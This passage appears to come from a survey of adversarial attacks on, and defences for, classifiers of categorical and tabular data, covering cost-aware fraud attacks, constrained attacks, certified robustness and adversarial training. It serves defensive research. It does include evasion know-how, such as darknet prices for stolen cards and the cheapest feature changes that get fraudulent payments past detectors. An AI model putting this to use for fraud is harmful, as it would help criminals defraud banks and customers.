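The time limit may explain part of the 80%. FSGS averaged about 270 runs per second, so it would reach the 1,000-second limit during its fourth round and never make a fifth change. But the first round takes only about 80 seconds and finds any single change that alters the label, so FSGS would have succeeded on every sequence if one change had always been enough.

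The classifiers must therefore have differed. Both groups used LSTMs, but Bao and colleagues' was 92% accurate, four points lower than Wang and colleagues'. The groups may also have defined the labels or split the data differently. Success rates on IPS depend on the classifier as well as the attack, so we can't rank the attacks by comparing rates from different papers.

IPS may also be a poor test of attacks that combine several changes. When Bao and colleagues changed one step at a time, step 19 shifted the classifier's output by more than 0.5 on average, while no other step shifted it by more than 0.2. If they number the steps from 0, step 19 is the most recent action, which a classifier would naturally rely on to predict the next one. They note that changing this step alone can be enough for a successful attack. A simple baseline would be to try all 1,102 other actions at that step, which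 would take about four seconds at the speed of their full greedy search.

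## Does counting changed features describe a real attacker?

Limiting an attacker to ε changed features assumes that every change is equally expensive, every combination of changes is possible, and every successful attack is equally valuable. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that none of these assumptions fits fraud. Their slides for the paper show a $267 Visa payment that a detector labels fraudulent when the recipient's email address ends in epfl.ch and genuine when it ends in gmail.com. A change in either direction counts as one feature, but a fraudster can open a Gmail account in minutes and would need to join a Swiss university to get an epfl.ch address.

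They also reject the idea that a change has to be hard to notice. It is unclear whether switching a payment's device from Android to iPhone is noticeable, and as long as the payment goes through, the fraudster has no reason to care. The relevant constraints are whether the fraudster can make the switch and how much it costs.

### Changes the attacker cannot make

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, point out that a fraudster can't switch to an rr.com address, because that domain is closed to new users. The allowed set *S*(*x*) excludes every record that contains an impossible change like this one.

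Limiting an attacker to leaving records out can make the search much smaller. An unrestricted attacker can flip any of the 826,000 cells in an electronic health record. If the attacker can't invent visits, a patient with four visits has only 4 × 4,130 = 16,520 cells to flip. If the attacker can only delete diagnoses, and the patient has ten, there are 848 candidates with up to six changes, and a computer could check them all within seconds.

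For some health data, it is hard to say who the attacker would be. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise earlier robustness studies for using a breast-cancer dataset, because the patients have no incentive to fool the classifier. They also have no obvious way to do so, since every feature comes from images taken by doctors.

Malware authors have a clear motive to evade detection, but they can usually add harmless behaviour to a program more easily than they can remove behaviour it needs. If a program has to send stolen files over the network, its author can't delete the network connection from the malware report without defeating the program's purpose. A suitable *S*(*x*) might therefore allow a "no" to become a "yes" but not the reverse.

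Other rules restrict which values can appear together. Suppose a payment's card type has to match its issuing bank. Changing either one alone gives an invalid record, but changing both may give a valid one. A greedy search that discards invalid records after each change never reaches the valid pair.

Such rules can make even an additive classifier hard to attack. Without them, the attacker sorts the features by gain and changes the top ε. Suppose instead that every change has the same gain but some pairs of changes are forbidden. The attacker then needs ε changes with no forbidden pair among them. If each change is a vertex and an edge joins every two changes that are allowed together, finding these ε changes is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

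### Changes with different prices

To replace the count with prices, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues give each feature a cost matrix. The entry in row *j* and column *k* is the price of changing the feature from value *j* to value *k*, and it is infinite if the change is impossible. The attacker's limit becomes

Σ *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′ᵢ) ≤ ε

where *c*ᵢ is the price for feature *i* and ε is now a sum of money. As with the cost that Lowd and Meek used for spam in 2005, the sum is the number of changed features if every price is 1. According to Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, researchers largely abandoned such costs for mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial images.

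Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues estimated prices for IEEE-CIS, a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, from online shops and darknet marketplaces:

| Change to a payment | Price |
|---|---|
| Different device type | $0.10 |
| Email address at yahoo.com | $0.12 |
| Email address at earthlink.net | $50 |
| Stolen Visa or Mastercard | $20 |
| Stolen Discover or American Express card | $25 |

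Two changes can cost an attacker $0.22 (a new device and a Yahoo address) or $75 (an EarthLink address and a stolen American Express card), about 340 times as much. The price can also depend on the direction of the change. In a second dataset, of bank account applications, switching from a free email address to a paid one costs $10, and switching back costs $0.10.

When features cost different amounts to change, the additive case becomes a knapsack problem. If the cost also depends on the new value, the attacker must also choose between an expensive value that works well and a cheaper one that works less well. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso use a greedy search. At each step, they make the change that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label per unit of cost.

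This rule can waste money. Suppose a fraudster has $20 and needs to lower the fraud score by 1.5. A stolen card lowers it by 2.0 for $20, and a new device lowers it by 0.4 for $0.10. The device gives a reduction of 4 per dollar and the card only 0.1, so a fraudster following the rule buys the device first. That leaves $19.90, which is too little for the card, though the card would have been enough by itself.

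A search that keeps several candidates could recover from this mistake. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso tried keeping 1, 10 and 100 candidates on IEEE-CIS, and the success rates were the same to the nearest percentage point. But the attacker in that test could change only the card type, email domain and device, which gives a greedy search few chances to go wrong.

Averaged over three kinds of classifier, the search succeeded on 45% of transactions with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a $10 budget lowered a random forest's accuracy on this dataset from 83.6% to 48.0%. On the bank account applications, a $1 budget lowered the random forest's accuracy from 72.3% to 42.8%.

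The changes an attacker can afford also increase in steps as the budget grows. On IEEE-CIS, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained networks to resist attackers with various budgets, then attacked each network with the budget it was trained for. Accuracy dropped steeply for budgets below $1, which are enough for a new device or a cheap email address. It then levelled off, and dropped again once the budget was large enough for more expensive addresses.

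### Attacks that do not pay

A fraudster who spends $45 to get a $30 payment accepted has fooled the classifier and lost money. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso therefore define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost:

*u*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ. If the gain *g* is the same for every altered version of a record, this condition becomes *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *g* − τ, so each record has its own budget. An attacker who only needs to break even would spend up to $200 altering a $200 payment and up to $2,000 altering a $2,000 payment.

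When a change makes the record less useful, the gain varies too. If a fraudster gets a $2,000 payment past the detector by routing it through a shell merchant whose owner keeps 30%, the gain falls to $1,400. The attacker then maximises *g*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) over the allowed records that the classifier mislabels. Malware that no longer runs has a gain of zero, so it is never worth making. The gain can also account for the risk of being caught. If a manual review stops a quarter of such payments, the expected gain is 25% lower.

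Requiring attacks to be profitable greatly lowers their success rate on TwitterBot, a dataset of about 3,400 Twitter accounts. The attacker wants a bot to pass as a human and can buy older accounts, likes and retweets. The search by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso succeeded 87% of the time with no limit on spending, but 22% of the time when the attacker had to at least break even. On IEEE-CIS the rates were 68% and 56%, so the break-even requirement protects the Twitter classifier much more than the payment classifier. The Twitter features are numerical, but the same calculation applies to categorical features.

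### Attacks that follow validity rules

Weights on single changes don't capture rules that link several features. *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a 2024 paper by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy on neural networks for tabular data, lists the attacks by Xu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues as supporting categorical features but not relationships between features. The paper's own attacks handle four kinds of rule: features that can't change, upper and lower bounds, feature types, and relationships between features.

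For example, LCLD, a dataset of loan applications, requires a loan's term to be 36 or 60 months. The number of open accounts also can't exceed the total number of accounts. To use such rules with gradients, Simonetto and colleagues turn them into a penalty:

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A valid application has a penalty of 0. An application with a term of 48 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 12 + 2 = 14.

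Their first attack, CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent), follows the gradient of the loss minus the penalties. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, and halves its step size when progress stalls. After each step it repairs the broken constraints it can, for instance by recomputing a feature that must equal the sum of two others.

MOEVA, an earlier attack by Simonetto and other colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered records and creates new ones from the best. It tries to lower the true label's probability, keep the changes small and satisfy the rules at the same time. CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MOEVA only on records where CAPGD fails.

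Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on phishing websites (URL), loan applications (LCLD), intensive-care patients (WiDS) and botnet traffic (CTU). They attacked only records from the class that matters, such as phishing sites or rejected loans, and counted an invalid record as a failed attack. The table shows the percentage of records that two of their five classifiers, TabNet and STG, still labelled correctly. TabNet uses attention to weigh the features, and STG learns which features to ignore.

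| Dataset | Relationship rules | Classifier | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 14 | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| URL | 14 | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| LCLD | Nonlinear | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| LCLD | Nonlinear | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| WiDS | 30 | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| WiDS | 30 | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
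| CTU | 360 | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU | 360 | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Even when its adversarial examples had to follow the rules, CAA reduced TabNet's accuracy to 11% or less on every dataset. STG was much more robust. On CTU, which has 360 rules, CAPGD failed against all five classifiers, so testing with that attack alone would have made TabNet look safe.

A model that looks robust can also fail when the attack runs for longer. Another network, VIME, still labelled 40.8% of the CTU records correctly after MOEVA's usual 100 rounds, but none after 1,000. STG remained robust even after 1,000 rounds.

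These results use a different limit from the attacks on purely categorical data. Simonetto and colleagues allow any changes that keep the record within a Euclidean (*l*₂) distance of 0.5 from the original. If the network receives one-hot vectors, replacing one category with another moves the record by √2, so the attacker can change only the numerical features. If the network receives category numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, the distance between two categories depends on their arbitrary order.

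An *l*₂ limit can also let an attacker change far more features than a limit on the count would. With every feature scaled to between 0 and 1, an attacker could move all 63 features of a URL record by 0.06 and stay within the limit. A success rate from this experiment therefore can't be compared with one for an attack limited to, say, five changed features.

### Tabular foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on two newer models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. Both are transformers pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. They classify a new record using labelled examples as context, with no further training on the task.

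The limit on distance was again 0.5. The table gives the percentage of records in the attacked class that each model labelled correctly before and after CAA.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
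| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were much easier to fool than STG but harder than TabNet, which ended up labelling fewer than 10% of records correctly on all three datasets. On URL, extending MOEVA's search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the share of records that the foundation models labelled correctly.

An attacker may not need access to the target model. Djilani and colleagues created altered loan applications by attacking another model, VIME, then submitted them to the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL. TabPFNv2 labelled 9.9% of them correctly and TabICL 8.8%, about the same as under a direct attack.

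Raising the distance limit from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference except on WiDS. This doesn't show that further categorical changes would be harmless, because with one-hot vectors even a limit of 1.0 is too small to allow one category to be swapped for another. Djilani and colleagues also left out CTU, the dataset with the most rules, and a malware dataset with 24,222 features, because the foundation models accept at most 500 features. The evidence on these models therefore doesn't cover malware.

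### An image attack on network traffic

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show the effect of an attack that ignores the rules. They tested CatBoost, a boosted-tree classifier, on 1,000 network traffic records. Each record has two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state.

HopSkipJumpAttack, a method designed for images, changed the classifier's prediction on 81.8% of the records. But it set the one-hot columns for the connection state to values as high as 247,739, which no network traffic could produce.

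In a second version, Silva and colleagues repaired each record after the attack had finished. They set the largest entry for each categorical feature to 1 and the others to 0, and rounded numbers that have to be whole. This made the records valid, but the share of changed predictions dropped to 42.9%. Repairing a record this way can undo a successful attack. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules at every step of the attack instead.

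The classifier was still vulnerable despite the lower figure. A2PM, a method that respects the rules for tabular data, changed 89.2% of predictions with valid records, a larger share than the image attack changed with impossible records.

Silva and colleagues measure distance by adding the Euclidean distance for the numerical features to the Hamming distance between one-hot vectors, so each substitution adds 2. Records beyond a threshold, about 4 in this test, count for less. The impossible records were about 147 away from the originals, which reduced the attack's adjusted rate from 81.8% to 0.12%.

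That adjustment could also lead an operator who ran only unmodified image attacks to conclude that a vulnerable classifier was robust. Silva and colleagues combine several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The classifier scored 13 in the worst case over the attacks suited to tabular data, but 73 in the worst case over the unmodified image attacks, because the adjustment had discounted most of the image attacks' successes.

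The threshold also allows both categories to change, in any combination. A UDP record with the connection state "reset" would pass, although UDP has no connections to reset. Silva and colleagues leave rules linking one feature to another for future work.

### The case for counting

Setting rules and prices requires knowledge that a tester may not have. Orsini and colleagues argue that writing rules for each kind of intrusion takes a lot of work because attack techniques and computer systems vary so much. Nobody can write rules in advance for a zero-day attack, which is one that defenders haven't seen before.

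The testing service AdvCat also doesn't need the meanings of the features. To protect private data, the owner of a classifier replaces every category with a number before sharing any records. A tester can still count changes in these records but can't judge how hard each change would be for an attacker to make.

Prices are also uncertain. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that the prices they use may fluctuate, and they don't study the effect of wrong prices. A result about attacks that change three features still holds if stolen cards become cheaper. But Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that is safe at the lower prices is also safe at higher ones.

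The same limit on the number of changed features is easy to state for different datasets, but the comparison is rough, because five changes can rewrite much of a short record and almost none of a long one. Orsini and colleagues allow up to five changed events in intrusion logs, but for news they allow changes to 10% or 20% of the words in a short political statement.

A limit on the number of changed features can be combined with other rules. AdvCat's algorithms accept a list of the features that the attacker may change, and for political statements they replace words only with paraphrases. Rules about combinations can also be included in *S*(*x*) if the search checks each candidate before submitting it to the classifier. Wang and colleagues' attack could use such a check too, but the search would then need a way around invalid intermediate records, such as testing changes in pairs.

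### What a count tells an operator

Suppose a bank knows that no two changes to a certain payment can alter its label. This remains true for a fraudster who can't change some features or has to follow extra rules, because the fraudster's options are a subset of those already ruled out. But if two changes do alter the label, the bank still has to check whether a fraudster could make them.

The bank can also convert the count into money. If only the device, email address and card can be changed, the cheapest way to change all three at the IEEE-CIS prices costs $0.10 + $0.12 + $20 = $20.22. A fraudster with less than $20.22 can make at most two changes, so a payment that is safe against any two changes is safe against this fraudster. A payment that is not safe against every pair of changes may still be safe against this fraudster, if the only pair that succeeds is the one that costs $75.

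A success rate is weaker evidence than such knowledge, because an attack may fail only because it didn't try enough combinations of changes. A success rate also gives every record the same weight. If 90% of fraudulent payments are still detected after two changes but the other 10% include the largest payments, most of the money could still be at risk. The bank can check this by discarding successful attacks that break a rule, then comparing what each remaining attack would cost the attacker with the value of the payment.

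When prices change, the bank has to recompute the amount but doesn't have to repeat the test. If the price of a stolen card fell to $5, three changes would cost $5.22, so a classifier that is safe against two changes would be safe only against fraudsters with less than $5.22 to spend.

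## How can robustness to a few changes be shown or improved?

A bank that attacks its own fraud model finds payments that get past it, but it can't conclude that the other payments are safe. The model's robust accuracy is the share of records it labels correctly whatever the attacker changes within the budget. An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may fool the model on more records. A lower limit requires certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the prediction on a given record.

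Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 records correctly. An attack fools it on 250 of these, and certificates prove that no allowed change can fool it on 400 others. Its robust accuracy is then between 40% and 67%, because a better attack might or might not fool it on the remaining 270 correctly labeled records.

The upper limit can be far too high. For example, the network VIME looked fairly robust on botnet traffic until the attack ran for longer.

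If a search always finds the best attack within a budget of feature changes, its failure certifies that no attack within that budget succeeds. An attacker can find the best attack by sorting the gains from feature changes in an additive classifier, comparing the leaves of a decision tree, or trying every candidate when the budget is small. For neural networks in general, finding the best attack is NP-hard, so researchers have designed classifiers that are easier to certify.

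### Voting on incomplete copies

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, build such a classifier by hiding most of each record:

1. Keep *k* of the *n* features, chosen at random, and replace the others with a symbol for "missing".
2. Classify this copy with a network trained on incomplete records.
3. Repeat for many copies and output the label with the most votes.

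If an attacker changes ρ features, a copy that keeps none of them is the same whether it comes from the original or altered record, so its vote can't change. The probability that a copy keeps none of the changed features is C(*n* − ρ, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

For an IPS sequence with 20 steps and two changes, the probability that a copy misses both changes is C(18, 5)/C(20, 5) = 0.55 when each copy keeps five steps. The attacker can therefore affect at most 45% of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes change from correct to wrong. With two labels, the correct label must keep more than half of the votes, so it needs about 95% of them before the attack. If each copy keeps only two steps, the probability of missing both changes rises to 0.81, and the correct label needs about 70%.

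| Steps kept (*k*) | Copies that miss two changes | Votes needed to certify two changes | Votes needed to certify five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 72% | 78% | Impossible |
| 4 | 63% | 87% | Impossible |
| 5 | 55% | 95% | Impossible |
| 6 | 48% | Impossible | Impossible |

With six steps, two changes can reach more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote proves nothing.

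With three or more labels, the requirement can be slightly lower. Levine and Feizi also certify a record if the correct label leads every other label by more than twice the share of votes that the attacker can affect. For *k* = 2 and three labels, 60% of the votes are enough if the other two labels split the rest equally.

The argument does not depend on which values the attacker substitutes. An IPS sequence has about 231 million candidates with one or two changes, but only C(20, 5) = 15,504 copies that keep five of its 20 steps, so the defender can classify them all and obtain an exact certificate. Longer inputs have too many copies to classify, so Levine and Feizi sample them. They use 1,000 copies to find the leading label and 10,000 to estimate its share, and their certificates hold with 95% confidence.

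The "missing" symbol is also easy to represent with categorical features. In a one-hot vector, it can be all zeros, which is equally far from every category. Levine and Feizi had to add colour channels to their images to get the same property.

### What the votes cost in accuracy

Small copies are easier to certify but harder to classify. Levine and Feizi measured this on MNIST's 784-pixel images:

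| Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack | Median number of certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | None |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

At first, keeping more pixels raises the number of certified changes because the classifier labels more copies correctly. Beyond about 45 pixels, it already labels most copies correctly, and keeping more mainly means that each changed pixel appears in more copies.

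A certificate for eight pixels means that any successful attack on the median image must change at least nine. Levine and Feizi also ran a black-box attack on the same classifier, which needed a median of 31 pixels to fool it or make it abstain. They ran this attack on only 275 images, so the two medians come from different samples, but they suggest that the median size of the smallest successful attack is between 9 and 31 pixels. The same black-box attack needed a median of nine pixels against an ordinary network. The certificates apply only to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network trained on complete images.

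Images suit this method because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, which may not be true of the features in a record. On IPS, Bao and colleagues found that one step influenced their classifier far more than any other. A copy with five of the 20 steps contains that step only 25% of the time. If the correct label depends mainly on that step, the classifier has to guess on the other copies and cannot reach 95% agreement.

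Interactions between features are lost even more often. Suppose a payment has 20 features, and the merchant and card type indicate fraud only in combination. With *k* = 5, about 5% of copies contain both, and with *k* = 2, about 0.5% do.

### Giving each feature to one submodel

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, propose feature partition aggregation, which divides the features into groups that do not overlap, trains a submodel on each group, and lets the submodels vote. Changing one feature can switch at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same as long as the number of changed features is no more than half the lead, rounded down after allowing for ties.

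Suppose ten submodels each see two of the 20 steps in an IPS sequence, and eight of them vote for the correct label. Two changes can reduce the vote from 8–2 to 6–4, so the predicted label stays correct, but three changes could produce a tie.

Two changes can affect 20% of the submodels, almost the same as the 19.5% of copies they can affect in randomized ablation with two steps per copy. Unlike the model used in ablation, each submodel always receives the same features, so it can specialise in them. It can also be any kind of model, including the boosted trees that often work best on tables, whereas ablation generally needs a model that can train on randomly missing inputs.

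Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both methods on two tables with numerical and categorical features. Weather has 128 features, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. Ames has 352 features, and a predicted house price has to be within 15% of the true price. For ablation, they used a tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues, which always certifies at least as many changes as the original.

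| Dataset | Method | Median number of certified changes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Ablation | 1 | 75.2% |
| Weather | Partition | 1 | 85.3% |
| Weather | Partition | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | Ablation | 1 | 67.2% |
| Ames | Partition | 1 | 84.6% |
| Ames | Partition | 3 | 65.5% |

Some of the difference is because the partition method used boosted trees and ablation used linear models, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that partitioning still did better when its submodels were linear too. Partitioning was also more than 1,000 times faster on both datasets, because it ran 21 submodels per prediction, while ablation classified up to 100,000 copies of the input.

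Its certificates involve no sampling and also cover an attacker who tampers with the training data. An attacker who controls one feature in every training record and in the record to be classified affects only one submodel.

Partitioning prevents the submodels from learning interactions between features in different groups. If one submodel receives the merchant and another receives the card type, neither can learn the effect of their combination. On IPS, only one submodel would receive the most informative step. Overlapping groups can reduce this loss, but computing the best certificate is then NP-hard in general.

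### Flipping cells in a sparse record

Ablation and partitioning treat absent and recorded diagnoses alike. In an electronic health record, nearly all of the 826,000 cells contain no diagnosis, so a random copy consists mostly of empty cells.

In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) have a classifier vote on copies of an input in which features are randomly changed instead of missing. They use a much lower probability for turning a 0 into a 1 than for turning a 1 into a 0. Using 1% for both would add more than 8,000 false diagnoses to a health record. On Cora-ML, a graph of linked papers, it would add about 28 false links per paper, compared with about six real ones.

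They obtain separate certificates for deletions and additions. Suppose each copy of a health record omits each recorded code with probability 0.6 and adds each absent code with probability 0.01. With two labels, their formula requires the correct label to receive about 70% of the votes to survive one deletion and about 83% to survive one addition. Deletions are easier to certify because the copies already lack many of the patient's codes but almost never contain any particular false code.

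The difference also appears in their experiments on Cora-ML, where the attacker edits yes-or-no attributes of the papers. When deletions and additions both had a flip probability of 10%, they certified an average of 2.0 changes, and randomized ablation did no better. When the probability was 80% for deletions and 1% for additions, the averages rose to 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions.

Certificates for deletions are useful against malware authors, even though these attackers mostly add behaviour. The defender computes the certificate on the record it receives, which the attacker may have already altered. If the attacker added five entries, deleting them restores the original, so a certificate against five deletions proves that the additions did not change the prediction.

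Bojchevski and colleagues extend the method to features with more than two categories by randomly replacing values with other categories. This may work poorly on IPS, where a random action looks like a real one. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to changes in a median of eight pixels by hiding values, compared with four for an earlier method that replaced them at random. They point out that a network can distinguish hidden pixels from the rest, but not randomly replaced ones.

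### Can a greedy search certify a record?

All these methods require a special classifier. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), however, Bao, Han and colleagues say that a greedy search solves the certification problem for any measurable classifier with "a mild smoothness constraint", although they call the problem NP-hard.

A greedy search can provide a certificate if there is a known limit on how far it falls short of the best attack. With a submodularity ratio of γ, the greedy gain is at least 1 − *e*^(−γ) times the best gain, so the best gain is at most the greedy gain divided by 1 − *e*^(−γ). Suppose the wrong label's margin is −0.8 and a greedy search raises it by 0.3. If γ = 1, the best attack raises the margin by at most 0.3/0.63 ≈ 0.47, which is less than the 0.8 needed to change the label. If γ = 0.26, the limit is about 1.3,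 so the search can't rule out a successful attack.

Overestimating γ can produce a false certificate. In the four-feature payment, greedy search with two changes lowers the fraud score by 2.2. If the bank wrongly assumed that the features had diminishing returns, it would take this to be at least 75% of the best possible reduction and conclude that two changes could lower the score by at most 2.93. Since the score starts at 3, the bank would certify the payment as "fraud". But the best pair of changes lowers the score by 3.4 and flips the label.

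The smoothness constraint therefore has to rule out large interactions. Requiring measurability doesn't do this, because any function on a finite set of records is measurable. Ordinary smoothness doesn't either, since the product that represents the payment's interaction is smooth.

A numerical limit on the score's curvature is more useful. If the curvature never exceeds *M* in any direction, the interaction between two substitutions is at most 2*M*, because each substitution moves the one-hot vector a distance of √2. Adding this allowance to the two largest separate gains gives a valid limit on the gain from any attack with two changes. For the payment, *M* is 2.5, so the limit is 1.2 + 1.0 + 5 = 7.2. This avoids the false certificate, but it is too loose to certify anything. With more changes, the allowance grows with the number of pairs of changes.

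A failed greedy search therefore proves robustness only when the defender has established a suitable limit for the trained classifier. Otherwise, it shows only that one more attack failed. Orsini and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Bao's, say that earlier proofs that greedy search is optimal required nonnegative parameters, a requirement they call unrealistic.

### Training against the attack

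Certificates measure robustness, and some of the methods above also improve it. Adversarial training aims only to improve it, by training the classifier on the attacker's best records:

minimise over θ the average of [ max *L*(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*) over *x*′ in *S*(*x*) with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖₀ ≤ ε ]

θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and the average is over the training records. The maximisation inside the brackets is the problem the attacker solves. The defender has to solve it repeatedly, because the best attack changes as the parameters change.

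A slow attack is therefore a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. SA, Xu and colleagues' exhaustive search over a few chosen features, would take about 500 days to attack all 21,214 of Wang and colleagues' training sequences once, with two changes each. PCAA would take about three and a half days handling one sequence at a time, and it can handle many at once. A faster, weaker attack would also save time, but the classifier would then learn to resist weaker examples.

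Xu and colleagues use PCAA in a defence called probabilistic adversarial training (PAdvT). For each batch of records, they run PCAA, draw altered records from the resulting distributions, and adjust the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on these records. After each batch, they raise the penalty on changes if the distributions exceed the cap and lower it if they stay below.

On AG's News, Xu and colleagues compared PAdvT with ordinary training and with training on HotFlip's character changes. They also tested a version based on TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the predictions for the original and altered records differ. The table shows error rates in percent. GGA is the fastest of the searches they compared with PCAA.

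| Training | No attack | HotFlip | SA | PCAA | GGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| HotFlip examples | 14.0 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 58.3 |
| PAdvT | 14.6 | 45.4 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| TRADES with PCAA | 14.3 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 42.3 |

PAdvT reduced the error under every attack, including those not used in training, but raised the error without an attack by 5.9 points. If every error counts equally and the attacker uses SA, PAdvT reduces total errors only when at least 15% of the items are under attack.

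The robust accuracy of the PAdvT classifier is at most 49%, since SA fooled it on the rest. The true figure could be much lower. Xu and colleagues report each attack separately, and counting an item as unsafe when any attack succeeds would give a tighter limit. They also call some of these figures success rates in the headings but error rates in the text. If the figures cover only items that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the limit drops to about 42%.

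The second test used IMDB film reviews, and the attacks could replace words only with synonyms. ASCC, a defence for text, trains on mixtures of the synonyms' embeddings. The *l*₂ defence trains on small movements of the embeddings in any direction.

| Training | LSTM, no attack | LSTM, SA | Convolutional network, no attack | Convolutional network, SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.5 | 94.9 | 15.2 | 82.0 |
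| *l*₂ defence | 32.5 | 79.7 | 37.4 | 67.0 |
| ASCC | 17.8 | 34.7 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| PAdvT | 18.6 | 37.3 | 18.9 | 36.4 |

PAdvT lowered accuracy by about three points and cut the error under SA by more than half. ASCC did slightly better on both measures, but PAdvT doesn't need similar categories to have nearby embeddings, so it could also protect classifiers of logs or payments. The poor results of the *l*₂ defence suggest that small changes to an embedding are a bad substitute for real replacements.

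Raising the cap on changes makes the classifier more robust but less accurate when there is no attack. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, SA's success rate dropped from 41.3% to 37.8%, but the LSTM's error without an attack rose from 16.1% to 18.4%.

Small differences between these defences may not be meaningful, since two tables give different errors under a genetic attack, 22.3% and 26.0%, for what appears to be the same PAdvT-trained LSTM. The evidence for PAdvT comes only from text, because Xu and colleagues did not test it on IPS or Splice. They explain that each dataset has at most 1,000 samples, but the same paper lists 242,467 instances for IPS and 3,190 for Splice.

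The closest evidence on fraud detection comes from Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. They report that adversarial training prevents performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and lowers performance by less than 7% when there is no attack.

### Training without attacks

Defenders can avoid running repeated attacks by making the classifier less sensitive to its features. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) measure this sensitivity with a score called IGSG (integrated gradient-smoothed gradient) and add a penalty based on the score to the training loss.

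The name refers to two standard measures. A smoothed gradient is the average gradient over noisy copies of an input, and an integrated gradient adds up the slopes along a path between two inputs. Integrated gradients are useful for categorical features because replacing one category with another moves the input along a whole path. On the curve −*t* + 3*t*², where HotFlip's estimate was wrong, the average slope from 0 to 1 is 2, which equals the true change.

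Zhou and colleagues report that their penalty raised accuracy under attack by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average compared with the best earlier robust training methods, with the clearest gains on data with many features. Their method doesn't use attacks during training, but measuring the improvement requires them, so these figures are also upper limits. A penalty on gradients could also make gradient-guided attacks less effective without removing the successful substitutions, so a fair test should include searches that don't use gradients.

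Such gains are also hard to compare across papers because the classifiers and attacks differ. *Tabular Bench* provides a benchmark for the adversarial robustness of deep tabular models, which previously had none.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent defence that resembles ablation and partitioning. The defence trains many classifiers on different subsets of the features and uses a random selection of these classifiers for each query. An attacker who sees only labels then gets inconsistent answers and needs more queries to find a successful change.

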